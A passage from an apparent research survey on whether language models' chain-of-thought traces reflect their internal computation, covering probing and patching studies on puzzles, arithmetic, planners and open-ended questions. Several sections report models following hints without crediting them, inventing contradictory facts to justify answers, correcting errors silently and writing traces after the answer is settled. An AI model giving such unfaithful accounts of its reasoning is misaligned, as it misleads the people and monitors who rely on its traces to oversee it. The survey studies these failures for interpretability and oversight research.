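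The 99% figure overstates how specific the patch's effect was. The first choice changed almost as often when the researchers patched the earliest layer, before the model had built the representation that its later layers share. At layer 4, the new first choice was a valid placement on the original board in only about 73% of cases, so the patch sometimes disrupted more than the intended fact. Random changes of the same size would be a useful comparison.

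Two further experiments give more specific evidence. Some of this model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, concentrate on particular rows, columns or boxes. When the researchers replaced the output of one such head with its average, illegal placements in that head's region scored higher, while those in a comparable region scored slightly lower. They found the same pattern with two more heads.

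In the last layer, the researchers found 91 neurons that each respond when one particular cell has a single candidate left. By that point, the model already ranks the correct digit first among the cell's nine options in 98.77% of such cases. Each neuron raises the scores of all nine options about equally, so it helps select the cell after earlier layers have selected the digit. On 1,000 grids with two such cells, they disabled the neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill. The probability of the correct placement fell by 59 percentage points, and the score for the other cell barely changed.

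A checker that requires a reason for each placement would mark every placement in this model's traces as unsupported. The activations supply a reason for many of them, which is that the cell had only one candidate left. A trace that omits the reason for a placement is therefore weak evidence that the model's computation had none. However, the neurons explain only this easiest kind of deduction, and Kniazev and Fijalkow studied a single small model trained on one kind of puzzle. Large models that learned Sudoku from ordinary text may represent the board differently.

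### Two results on arithmetic

In arithmetic, the trace usually contains the intermediate results, but it is an open question whether the model has worked out the answer before writing them. In an early version of their study, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) called it "Think-to-Talk" when the model reaches the answer first and then explains it in the trace, and "Talk-to-Think" when the model reaches the answer by writing the trace.

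The final version, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), favors the second. The researchers gave models controlled multi-step arithmetic problems, examined when each result appeared in the activations, and intervened to measure how strongly the trace affected the answer. The models computed the intermediate results and the answer as they wrote the trace, and had not derived the answer when they finished reading the problem. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the traces faithfully reflect the models' internal computation.

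By contrast, Cox and colleagues found that on simpler yes-or-no questions, probes could often read the final answer from activations before the trace began. Steering those activations flipped the answer in more than half of cases, so the model's early leaning influenced its answers to those questions.

The other arithmetic result comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The researchers built a more interpretable substitute for parts of the model, used it to map which internal features influence which others, and tested the map by changing features in the original model. For instance, when Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it carried out two steps of reasoning without writing the first. Its activations represented Texas and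 then Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

In Anthropic's example of 36 + 59, the model also combined results it had not written out. It reached 95 by two parallel paths but afterwards described carrying the 1.

The two results are compatible, partly because the tasks differ in length. A model's number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can take without writing anything, as the survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also points out. A two-digit sum fits within that limit, but a long enough chain of calculations doesn't.

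Kudo and colleagues' models wrote their traces before the answer, so the written results could affect it. Claude gave its explanation after answering "95", so the explanation couldn't have affected that answer. To produce the explanation, the model needed only to describe addition in the usual way, as many textbooks and websites do.

Because the two studies differ in problem length, timing and model, comparing them can't show which difference matters most. A better test would have one model do sums of increasing length, once writing the carries before the answer and once explaining the answer afterwards. Zhu, Wang and Sui have already done part of this test. When they changed the numbers in written multiplications, including the carries, their model usually continued from the altered number.

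The two studies also describe the computation at different levels of detail. A model may use the line "36 + 59 = 95" to continue a longer calculation and still have computed the 95 through parallel paths that the line doesn't show. The trace would then be faithful about the order of the results but wouldn't show how the model got each one. An auditor could use it to study whether the model used the 95, but not how the model adds.

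It is also unclear how often models misdescribe their arithmetic in this way. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those prompts.

### Valid actions and state facts in planners

A plan is usually a list of actions, so the text doesn't show whether the model keeps track of the situation those actions produce. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, looked for information about that situation in versions of Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model with 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the model on plans for the blocks world, with 3 to 5 blocks, and for a simplified delivery problem with packages and an airplane. The versions that wrote only actions produced valid plans for almost all new problems of the same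 size.

The researchers stopped each plan at a random step, appended every possible next action in turn, valid or not, and probed the activations at that action's tokens. Probes on the middle and later layers separated valid actions from invalid ones almost perfectly.

Probes for facts about the state gave less consistent results. A probe detected perfectly whether the robot arm was empty, but probes were much worse at detecting whether one particular block was on another. Some actions are valid only if one block is on another, so the model may still hold this information in a form that these probes don't capture, as with the Sudoku cells. Emami and colleagues also point out that the arm is empty about half the time, whereas most statements about pairs of blocks are false, and this imbalance can lower the probe's score.

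The probabilities that the models gave to actions led to a different conclusion than the probes did. The first column below shows how often a model gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one. The other columns show results for problems with six blocks, one more than in training.

| Training plans | All valid actions rated above invalid ones (blocks / deliveries) | Goal reached, 6 blocks | Plan fully valid, 6 blocks |
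|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% / 82% | 0% | 72% |
| Random walks that never revisit a state | 36% / 33% | 53% | 53% |
| Optimal plans | 9% / 4% | 59% | 64% |

Probes could read information about which actions were valid from the activations of the model trained on optimal plans, but the model seldom used this information when assigning probabilities to actions. This isn't necessarily a fault, because training rewarded the model for predicting the best next action, not for giving a valid but useless action a higher probability than an invalid one. The probes also had an advantage, since they read the activations after the model had processed the action, while the model assigned its probabilities beforehand.

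In the six-block results, the probes still worked for the random-walk model even though it reached no goals. Emami and colleagues see this as a further mismatch, but most of the model's plans were valid, and the probes measured validity. The model had trained on short walks and may not have learned to reach a distant goal.

The study also included versions trained to write out the full state after every action. This made no significant difference to how well probes could read whether an action was valid. The action-only models therefore seem to track enough of the state to recognize an impossible action, though the plans they write don't show this tracking. The study didn't test whether the models use this information to choose actions.

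### Tracking beliefs through a logic problem

Researchers can also track what a model would answer at each point in its trace. In *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025) set out to do this as a model solved a logical problem, to identify which parts of the trace influence the answer and which are "fake reasoning manufactured to sound plausible". A later post, *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, classes their method as active intervention rather than reading beliefs with probes.

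If the model's expected answer changes sharply after one sentence, that sentence probably mattered. If it is the same throughout, the model may have settled on the answer at the start and written a trace to fit, a possibility that *Measuring beliefs of language models during chain of thought* also raises. (On easy knowledge questions, *Reasoning Theater* reports that probes can read the final answer long before the text reveals it.)

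In a logic problem, a solver can compute which answers remain possible after each deduction, and these can be compared with the model's expectation. If the written steps have ruled out all but one answer and the model's expectation hasn't changed, the model probably hasn't used those steps. If its expectation settles on one answer while several are still possible, the model has either guessed or worked out something that isn't in the written steps.

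But a flat stretch doesn't prove that a sentence was useless. In the four-clause satisfiability example, "suppose c is false" doesn't change the verdict by itself, but the contradiction that follows depends on it. Tracking beliefs about intermediate facts as well as the final answer would help find such steps.

### Correct answers after wrong traces

When a trace ends in a wrong answer, the model's activations might still contain the right one. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested this in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, using 1,319 school word problems and two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They had each model solve a problem with a written trace and saved its activations. They then gave the model the same problem with an instruction to write only the answer, replaced the activation at the end of the prompt with one from the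 trace, and let the model continue. They repeated this for every token of the trace and about half the layers.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with a written trace | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Right without a trace | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Right after at least one patch | 99.5% | 99.7% |

For all but six problems, at least one patch led Llama to the right answer, including almost all the problems where the original trace had failed. But requiring only one success per problem is a very lenient criterion. In a control experiment on 100 problems, about 65,000 of Llama's patches succeeded, or 650 per problem. Since roughly a quarter of its patches succeeded, it must have had more than 2,000 attempts at a typical problem. When the researchers replaced the successful patches with random activations of the same size, 20.7% still led to the right answer. The original content clearly mattered,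 but with so many attempts, random patches would probably also have solved many of the problems at least once.

The share of patches that succeed is more informative. When the original trace ended in a wrong answer, a median of about 8% of patches succeeded. A problem with a correct trace had a higher patch success rate than one with an incorrect trace in about 82% of comparisons.

Many of the successful patches made the model ignore the instruction and write out a new solution rather than reveal a finished answer. These full solutions were right 62.5% of the time. When the patched model wrote only an answer, it was right 10.8% of the time, slightly more than the 8.7% without a patch. Patches from the beginning of a trace worked better than those from the end, and patches from verbs worked better than those from numbers. If the trace had been gradually building up a hidden answer, patches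 from the end and from numbers should have worked better.

In one published example, the model must work out how long 720 grams of food will last three cats that each need 120 grams a day. Llama's trace left out the number of cats and gave six days. The researchers then took an activation from the word "need", 13 tokens into the trace and probably before the mistake. When they patched it in, the model wrote a new calculation and got the correct answer, two days. The activation may have contained little more than a tendency to reason step by step. In support of this, patching from one early position and layer let the model solve 80% of the problems when it had room to write, close to the 84.6% it solved with an ordinary trace.

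The results therefore show that a model can often solve a problem that one of its traces got wrong. They are weaker evidence that the model had the right answer internally while it wrote the wrong one. The most relevant test of this limited the patched model to fewer than 25 tokens, which left it little room to start again. Patches from the last quarter of the trace worked best in that test, but the researchers had to try at least 50 positions and layers to get that result.

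### A readable signal that doesn't help

A model might also have internal information about whether its search is on the right track. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) looked for this information using ChainSearch, a version of the numbers game Countdown. The solver gets six numbers and combines some or all of them to reach a target. After each calculation, the model writes the numbers that remain, and it writes "BACK" when it returns to an earlier position.

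Every position in the puzzle can be labeled by whether the target is still reachable without going back. In a small version with the numbers 2, 5 and 10 and a target of 52, the move 5 × 10 = 50 leaves the target one addition away. The move 2 + 5 = 7 is also legal, but it leads to a dead end because no calculation with the remaining numbers, 7 and 10, gives 52.

(These labels are easy to get wrong by hand. For the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target 425, Nwadike and colleagues describe 6 × 75 = 450 as a dead end. But 450 − (3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10) is 425. This may be only a slip in the illustration. If the labeling program made similar mistakes, the probes learned from some false labels.)

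The researchers trained a model with only 3 million parameters on search traces, and it solved 71% of new puzzles. Probes predicted whether the final answer would be right, and they did better than chance from early in the trace. By the end, their AUROC was about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. The early predictions may partly reflect how hard the puzzle is. Late in the trace, the text largely shows whether the model has reached the target, so the probes add little to what a checker could learn by reading it.

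Next, the researchers tried to improve the model's reasoning by steering it toward "correct". They got the steering directions from the probes' weights, from the average difference between correct and incorrect cases, and from direct optimization to make correct final answers more likely. They varied the layer, component, position and strength, but nothing helped consistently. In one of the better results, steering with an optimized direction corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong. The 95% interval for the net effect runs from about −1.4 to +2.9 percentage points, so a large benefit is unlikely. Steering at more points in the trace mostly produced more wrong answers.

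Researchers can read from the activations whether the model is on track or in a dead end, but they can't use that signal to control the model. Steering changed how often the model went back, but not in a consistent way that went with better reasoning. This doesn't prove that the signal has no effect on the model's reasoning. Pushing an activation toward "on track" gives the model no information about which two numbers to combine, and in a dead end it might discourage the model from going back. A more direct test would be to push the signal toward "dead end" in a good position and count how often the model then writes "BACK".

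## The same questions tested on open-ended tasks

People mostly use language models for tasks other than puzzles, such as answering questions about a contract or a disease. No program can check every step of a model's trace on these tasks, so researchers rely on human annotators, other language models, or tests of the answer alone. Several studies have used these methods to investigate the same questions as the puzzle experiments. Their findings are mostly the same, but results often differ more between models than between puzzles and other tasks.

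### Wrong training traces in question answering

The maze experiments showed that small models could learn to give right answers after traces that had nothing to do with the problem. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) reports a companion experiment on questions about a text. It uses questions that a program could split into two steps, classifying the question and then finding the relevant fact. One question lists a man's jobs and asks where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University. The correct trace names the relation "during" and cites the line about his job at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975.

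The researchers made the wrong traces by substituting a wrong relation and a wrong fact but keeping the right answer. They fine-tuned pretrained models on three datasets. CoTemp has questions about events that overlap in time, MARCO has real search queries with web passages, and bAbI has simple exercises in combining facts.

| Model and dataset | No traces | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
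| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CoTemp | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoTemp | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MARCO | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, bAbI | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Wrong traces beat correct ones in three of the seven rows so, as in the maze work, correct traces don't reliably produce better answers. But traces of either kind seldom helped much. The only large gain over training without traces is Qwen's on MARCO, where its score without traces, 3.4%, is so far below Llama's 33.4% that something probably went wrong in training or scoring. These results are therefore closer to those of the pretrained maze model, which showed no clear gain from swapped traces, than to those of the small models trained from scratch.

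The wrong traces were also less wrong than intended. On CoTemp, models trained to cite wrong facts still cited the right ones in 57% and 74% of their traces, and on MARCO they did so more often than the models trained on correct traces. Either the training partly failed or the scoring was lenient. In the mazes, by contrast, no trace from a swapped model passed the checker.

Bhambri and colleagues also conclude that correct traces and correct answers are only weakly related. On bAbI, a model trained on correct traces gave a right answer after a faulty trace on 71.5% of problems and after a correct trace on 22.6%, so about three-quarters of its right answers followed a faulty trace. In the maze data, about 14% of right answers did. The likely reason for the difference is that the bAbI questions don't require a trace, since models trained without traces got more than 96% right.

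The statistical evidence for independence is weaker. The researchers tested only the models trained on wrong traces, found no significant association, and took this as confirmation that none existed. A non-significant result can't confirm that, and these are the models in which one would least expect a link.

In a separate part of the study, 100 people rated four kinds of trace on a five-point scale. Traces from DeepSeek-R1 were usually the best training material, but participants gave them about 3.3 to 3.5 for clarity and related qualities, compared with 4.6 to 4.9 for the correct traces the program wrote. Two questions, labeled "faithfulness", asked whether steps were missing and whether the reasoning fitted the passage. People can answer both from the text, but their answers don't show whether the model used the steps.

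### Answers that probes can read early

In puzzles, models seemed to settle easy questions before writing much and to work out longer calculations in the trace. *Reasoning Theater* tests for the same contrast on two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and many of its questions mainly require recall. The researchers used a cleaned version with 5,280 questions. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics that usually take several steps of reasoning.

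The researchers tried to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, from successively longer parts of their traces. They used three methods:

- A probe read the answer from the model's activations.
- The model itself had to answer at once, without finishing its trace.
- Another language model, the monitor, read the text so far and named the answer it pointed to, or replied "N/A" if it pointed to none.

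On MMLU, the first two methods were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. The researchers compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose along the trace. For R1, the difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS showed a much weaker contrast between easy and hard questions, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

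On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe predicted R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before the trace began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times. The researchers call this performative reasoning. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe predicted the answer for version 2 of the language until step 38, when R1 identified the question as being about version 3. The text and the probe's prediction then changed together.

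"Performative" may be too strong a word for the easy questions. R1 may have been checking a first guess, which it would have abandoned if it had found a problem. First guesses on easy questions are usually right, so they would usually match the final answer anyway. The early-exit results give a rough estimate of how much such checking helps. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, it used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of its original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% halved the tokens, also at 97% of the original accuracy. (The paper's headline figures are savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.) This suggests that most of the text on MMLU, though not quite all, was unnecessary for the answer.

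Traces also showed fewer signs of hesitation when the probe was consistently confident. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. These traces contained about 0.020 reconsiderations, realizations and reversals per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. But the researchers found that neither the doubts in the text nor the shifts in the probe consistently came first.

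Simple linear probes performed near chance here, so the researchers used a more powerful probe that learns which tokens in the trace to weight most heavily. Success with a more powerful probe is weaker evidence that the model had settled on an answer. The forced answers are a useful check because they come from the model itself.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* adds a different control by using separate probes for the final answer and for the option the model is about to mention. On synthetic logic problems, just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, the probes identified that candidate 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. Probe accuracy for the final answer rose from chance 16 tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion to 85.7% one token before. On MMLU, with Qwen3-8B, the probes identified the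 final answer much more accurately than the next option mentioned. This fits the contrast between recall and step-by-step deduction, but the researchers changed the model, the positions and the type of probe along with the task, and they don't attribute the difference to any one of these.

Results from arithmetic also support the distinction between an answer that probes can read and one the model has settled on. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could read carries from the activations during a calculation, but the model's preferred answer usually became correct and stayed correct only near the end of the trace.

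### When logic puzzles and science questions are settled

A fairer comparison would use the same models and the same measure on a puzzle and on an open-ended task. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) come close in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They tested three open-weight models on two sets of competition mathematics, the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, and GPQA-Diamond. They cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence. The commitment boundary is the sentence after which confidence rose most.

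The rise was usually abrupt. In GPT-OSS 20B's mathematics traces, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Across the four tasks, Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after 13–23% of its trace, while GPT-OSS reached it after 43–68%. The boundary's position therefore depended more on the model than on the task.

This seems to conflict with *Reasoning Theater*, where difficulty mattered most, but Scalena and colleagues kept only traces that helped the model. They discarded every question it could answer correctly without a trace, and every trace that raised its confidence in the right answer by less than 50 points. This removed most of the easy questions, on which *Reasoning Theater* found its largest effect.

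They call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without influencing it. In a test on GPT-OSS's mathematics traces, they changed 20% of the numbers on one side of the boundary. The model kept its answer in 95% of runs when the changes came after the boundary and in 61% when they came before. With half the numbers changed, it kept its answer in 72% and 27% of runs, respectively. So later text can still change the answer if enough of it is corrupted. The two conditions also weren't equivalent, because when the researchers altered the earlier text, they removed the later text, which the model might have used to correct the errors.

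*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports a similar pattern on other hard benchmarks, where models wrote about 32–67% of their reasoning tokens after their answer had changed for the last time. These figures don't show whether the models needed the earlier steps to reach that answer.

### Right answers after unsupported steps

The puzzle checkers often found right answers after faulty steps. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) tests for the same pattern in ordinary reading and argument, using traces from ten models. The questions come from two datasets that require combining facts from Wikipedia passages and two based on reasoning exams. Human annotators judged all 2,044 steps in 437 traces and agreed well with each other (kappa = 0.82).

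Pham and colleagues call a step unfaithful if the given text neither states nor implies it. They call this property "context faithfulness" and distinguish it from "process faithfulness". Context faithfulness differs from faithfulness as defined at the start. Their test is closer to trace validity, except that a passage replaces the puzzle's rules and a person replaces the checker.

Of the traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. The same calculation for the Searchformer-style maze model gives about 10%. In both studies, some traces with a wrong step still reached the right answer, but the share was much higher for text.

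Part of the difference probably comes from the tasks. A model can guess the right answer to an exam question with a few options, but a guessed path through a maze almost never works. The annotators also marked steps that bring in outside knowledge, even though that knowledge may be true. Pham and colleagues picked traces on which three language-model judges had disagreed, so the 49.5% applies to hard cases and doesn't estimate how often models in general reach correct answers despite bad steps.

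The kinds of error differed by task. On the two exam datasets, at least 98% of errors were faulty inferences, such as reversing a condition or concluding more than the premises allow. On the Wikipedia questions, at least 97% came from mishandling evidence, such as attaching a fact to the wrong person. The share of unsupported steps was 44–49% on the Wikipedia questions and 29–31% on the exams. A program that checks only whether conclusions follow from stated premises, as some of the puzzle checkers do, would catch most of the exam errors and miss most of the Wikipedia errors.

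### Arguments for contradictory answers

Pairs of nearly identical formulas revealed models that tended to answer "satisfiable". *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to general knowledge by reversing comparisons. For example, the answer can't be "yes" to both "Does Buffalo have a larger area than Lota?" and "Does Lota have a larger area than Buffalo?" The researchers wrote 7,400 such pairs about places, films, books and other subjects and collected ten traces for each question.

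A pair counted as unfaithful only if it met three conditions, which were meant to exclude occasional slips. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to that type of question had to lean toward "yes" or "no" overall, and it had to do worse on the question whose right answer went against that leaning.

| Model | Pairs counted as unfaithful |
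|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no long trace | 16.3% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens | 3.2% |

In one pair, Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the release dates of two films. It answered "yes" to one question in all 25 attempts and to its reverse in 23 of 25, giving one film different dates to make each answer fit. In many of the 227 pairs the researchers read closely, a model changed facts in this way. In others, a model switched its standard of comparison, for example using a city's own area in one trace and a larger urban area in the other.

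The researchers interpret this as justification after the fact. They found that probes could partly detect the leaning before the trace began, which supports this interpretation. But they acknowledge that the wording of the question may instead change which facts the model recalls, and that those facts may then determine the answer. In that case, the trace would describe the computation accurately, although the facts in it would be unreliable. The same doubt applies to the paired formulas, because a bias shows that something other than the logic affects the verdict, but not when it does so.

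A longer trace wasn't always better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more contradictions with a 64,000-token limit than with a 1,024-token limit. It often declined to answer for lack of information under the smaller limit, but made up reasons for an answer under the larger one. The models all date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

Arcuschin and colleagues also found silent corrections in ordinary mathematics problems where they had planted no errors. In one, a man has twice as many bananas left as he has eaten, and GPT-4o wrote that y = 2 × y. A few lines later it wrote the correct equation, y = 2 × 70 = 140, and never mentioned the change. This agrees with the planted-error experiments, though newer models seemed to do it less than those in earlier work. On problems from the Putnam competition, a very hard undergraduate mathematics contest, the researchers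 more often found what they call unfaithful shortcuts, in which a clearly illogical step leads to the right answer with no acknowledgment in the trace. They examined only traces with right answers, so the selection gap may affect these results too.

### Hints that models follow without saying so

Researchers have continued the hint tests that began in 2023. In an August 2026 replication, they gave six kinds of hint to thirty models, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The hints included a user's opinion, a professor's supposed view and leaked grading code, and each pointed to an option that the model hadn't chosen without the hint. Every model still followed some hints, though less often when the hint was wrong.

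All thirty models credited the hint in their traces more often when it had led them to a wrong answer than when the hint was right. The median gap was about 34 percentage points. Some of this gap comes from the test's design. A right hint appears only on questions that the model first got wrong, and the model may solve such a question by itself on a second attempt and have no reason to credit the hint. When questions that the model sometimes solved unaided were removed, the median gap fell to about 19 points, but every model still had a gap.

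If a model switches to a wrong option that only the hint recommends, auditors can be much more confident that the hint caused the switch. An arithmetic answer that only an edited number can produce is similar evidence that the model used that number.

The newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models show users only a summary of their reasoning. The replication therefore had to rely on these summaries, which may omit a hint that the full trace mentions. Comparing how often one model discloses right and wrong hints is still reasonable if its summaries are mostly accurate, but it is not reasonable to compare these models' disclosure rates with those from older models' full traces.

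The measured rate of disclosure also depends on which model judges the traces. An older Claude model found far less disclosure than a newer one in the same traces, and the replication did not reproduce the published figures for DeepSeek-R1. Young's earlier study of open-weight models used two classifiers, which at least makes such disagreements visible.

### Measures of faithfulness on text

If researchers could measure faithfulness directly, they wouldn't need hints or planted errors. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, propose a measure that compares two kinds of dependence within a trace. A language model first marks which earlier steps logically support each later step. The researchers then measure how strongly the audited model's predictions depend on those supporting steps (D₂) and how much further they depend on the rest of the earlier trace (D₁). The score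 is

unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂).

If an answer follows from steps 2 and 4 but the model's prediction also changes noticeably when step 3 is visible, the extra change adds to D₁. D₁ is zero when the model depends only on the steps that logically support what it writes.

To test the measure, Liu and colleagues gave models secret information and told them not to mention it. When the secret was the answer, the score for the answer step rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of mathematics problems and from 5.5% to 7.7% on questions about Wikipedia passages, while the score for the whole trace didn't rise. When the secret was an outline of the solution, the score for the whole trace rose, from 26.0% to 32.8% on the Wikipedia questions. The measure thus rises roughly where the secret information should have an effect. But it may also count harmless influences, since a model's choice of words can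 depend on earlier sentences that are logically irrelevant to the current step.

The scores had no consistent link with correctness. Liu and colleagues used Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher score than a random right one, minus the chance that it has a lower one. For whole traces from their largest model, wrong answers were slightly less faithful than right ones on the two mathematics sets (0.19 and 0.15) and slightly more faithful on the Wikipedia questions (−0.18). However, unfaithfulness at the answer step correlated with uncertainty about the answer, with coefficients between 0.33 and 0.80 across models and datasets.

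This looks different from the maze results, where valid traces and right answers were closely linked, but the maze checker measured validity. The edited arithmetic tasks are a better comparison. In those tasks, models that had solved the original task were more likely to follow the edit. Liu and colleagues found no such pattern even in mathematics, so the type of measure may explain the difference better than the type of task.

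*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen et al., 2026) compared eleven ways of detecting unfaithful traces with human judgment. Detection was harder in knowledge-heavy subjects and with stronger models. Three of the methods also appeared in the 2023 tests. *FaithCoT-Bench* reports the following agreement with human labels on a set of logic questions (kappa, where 0 is chance):

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
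|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding mistakes | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Removing steps | −0.08 | −0.06 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Answering early | −0.11 | −0.15 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

These low figures don't show that the methods fail. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judges applies here, so the labels and the experiments may disagree because they measure different things. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) also found that the benchmark's documentation had not matched its data on what the four label codes meant. The labels themselves were sound, but anyone following the documentation would have scored the methods against the wrong categories.

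### One test across many tasks

Scalena and colleagues used the same models and the same measure on logic puzzles and science questions, and two other studies cover a wider range of tasks. None of the three uses a program to check every step, so they can compare reliance across tasks but can't relate it to whether the steps are valid.

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) gave twelve open-weight reasoning models the opening of a flawed argument as if the models had written it, then let them continue. They count a model as faithful if the planted argument changes its reasoning or answer and if everything it writes is consistent. A model may reject the planted argument, but it must say what is wrong with it. The test covers only cases where the planted argument contradicted the model's original view.

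| Task | Faithful cases | Share of cases the test could use |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 24% | 63% |
| Mathematics | 28% | 87% |
| Medical research abstracts | 52% | 91% |
| Claims about tables | 58% | 75% |
| Accepting or rejecting papers | 58% | 47% |
| Logical deduction | 58% | 74% |
| Legal questions | 70% | 75% |

The results don't split cleanly between checkable and open-ended tasks. Models scored the same on logical deduction, the task closest to a constraint puzzle, as on judging papers and tables, but far lower on mathematics and code. Han and colleagues attribute the low scores to silent corrections. A model has to fix a calculation error before its solution can work, and often does so without comment, but it can leave a doubtful legal argument uncorrected. Models did the same in the planted-error experiments on school arithmetic. A low score in mathematics may therefore mean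 that models correct errors silently rather than that they ignore their traces.

Models also differed greatly on the same task. On logical deduction, Qwen3-32B was faithful in 89% of cases and GPT-OSS 120B in 9%. In two families of small models, adding reinforcement learning after ordinary fine-tuning lowered the overall faithfulness score, from 60% to 46% in one family and from 61% to 51% in the other. This agrees with the 40-task study of models rewarded only for answers, in which traces became less important on about half the tasks. After adjusting for model and task, Han and colleagues found almost no correlation between accuracy and faithfulness (0.09, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.31).

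Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, reach the opposite conclusion about reinforcement learning. They removed one sentence at a time from the written reasoning of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. For a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the answer changed 91% of the time on school arithmetic and 40% of the time when judging whether a film review was positive. The figure for OpenAI's o4-mini was 88% on both tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 5% on arithmetic and 15% on film reviews. They conclude that only models trained to reason through reinforcement learning truly use their written steps.

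Their figures for o4-mini are hard to accept. In a companion test, they gave the model a single sentence of its reasoning and checked whether it still reached its original answer. On the film reviews, it reached the same answer only 1.6% of the time. A review is either positive or negative, so guessing would match the original answer about half the time. It is more likely that missing or unreadable replies were counted as changed answers than that the model reversed its verdict almost every time, and the same error would inflate the 88%. The low figures for other models are ambiguous for a different reason, which is that a model can often reconstruct a deleted sentence from the ones around it. Changing a number to one whose effect on the answer is known avoids both problems, but nobody can compute what the new answer should be for a film review.

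## Arguments over how far puzzle results apply

Position papers from 2025 and 2026 disagree about what readers can learn from a model's trace, and so about how far the puzzle results apply to other tasks. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it is about what makes a trace an explanation.

### Whether to read a trace as thinking

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, first posted in April 2025, that people should stop reading a model's trace as its thinking. Several of them also ran the maze experiments, and formal tasks are central to their case. DeepSeek-R1 writes pages of text even for small problems, and it is far from clear how anyone could verify that text. Readers notice phrases such as "aha" or "wait a minute" and assume the reasoning is sound. A model trained to imitate a search algorithm writes in a fixed format, so a program can check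 every line. In the maze experiments, such checks found invalid traces followed by right answers, and models trained on swapped traces still solved mazes. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a trace may not matter in natural language either, where fluent wording makes this harder to see.

Checkers find faults that a casual reader would miss, such as the false "none matches" lines in the cryptarithms. But the results from the swapped-trace models don't show that the traces of ordinarily trained models are meaningless. Kambhampati and colleagues also say their main question is whether the solution follows logically from the prompt and the trace. Answering that question about validity can't establish what the model computed internally.

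They also give a formal version of the maze study's speculation that a trace works like a helpful addition to the prompt. For a task T, an added text A helps if

P(solved | T and A) > P(solved | T).

Both gibberish and a correct proof could satisfy this inequality, and the proof might do so because of its meaning. The proposal therefore does not settle the dispute.

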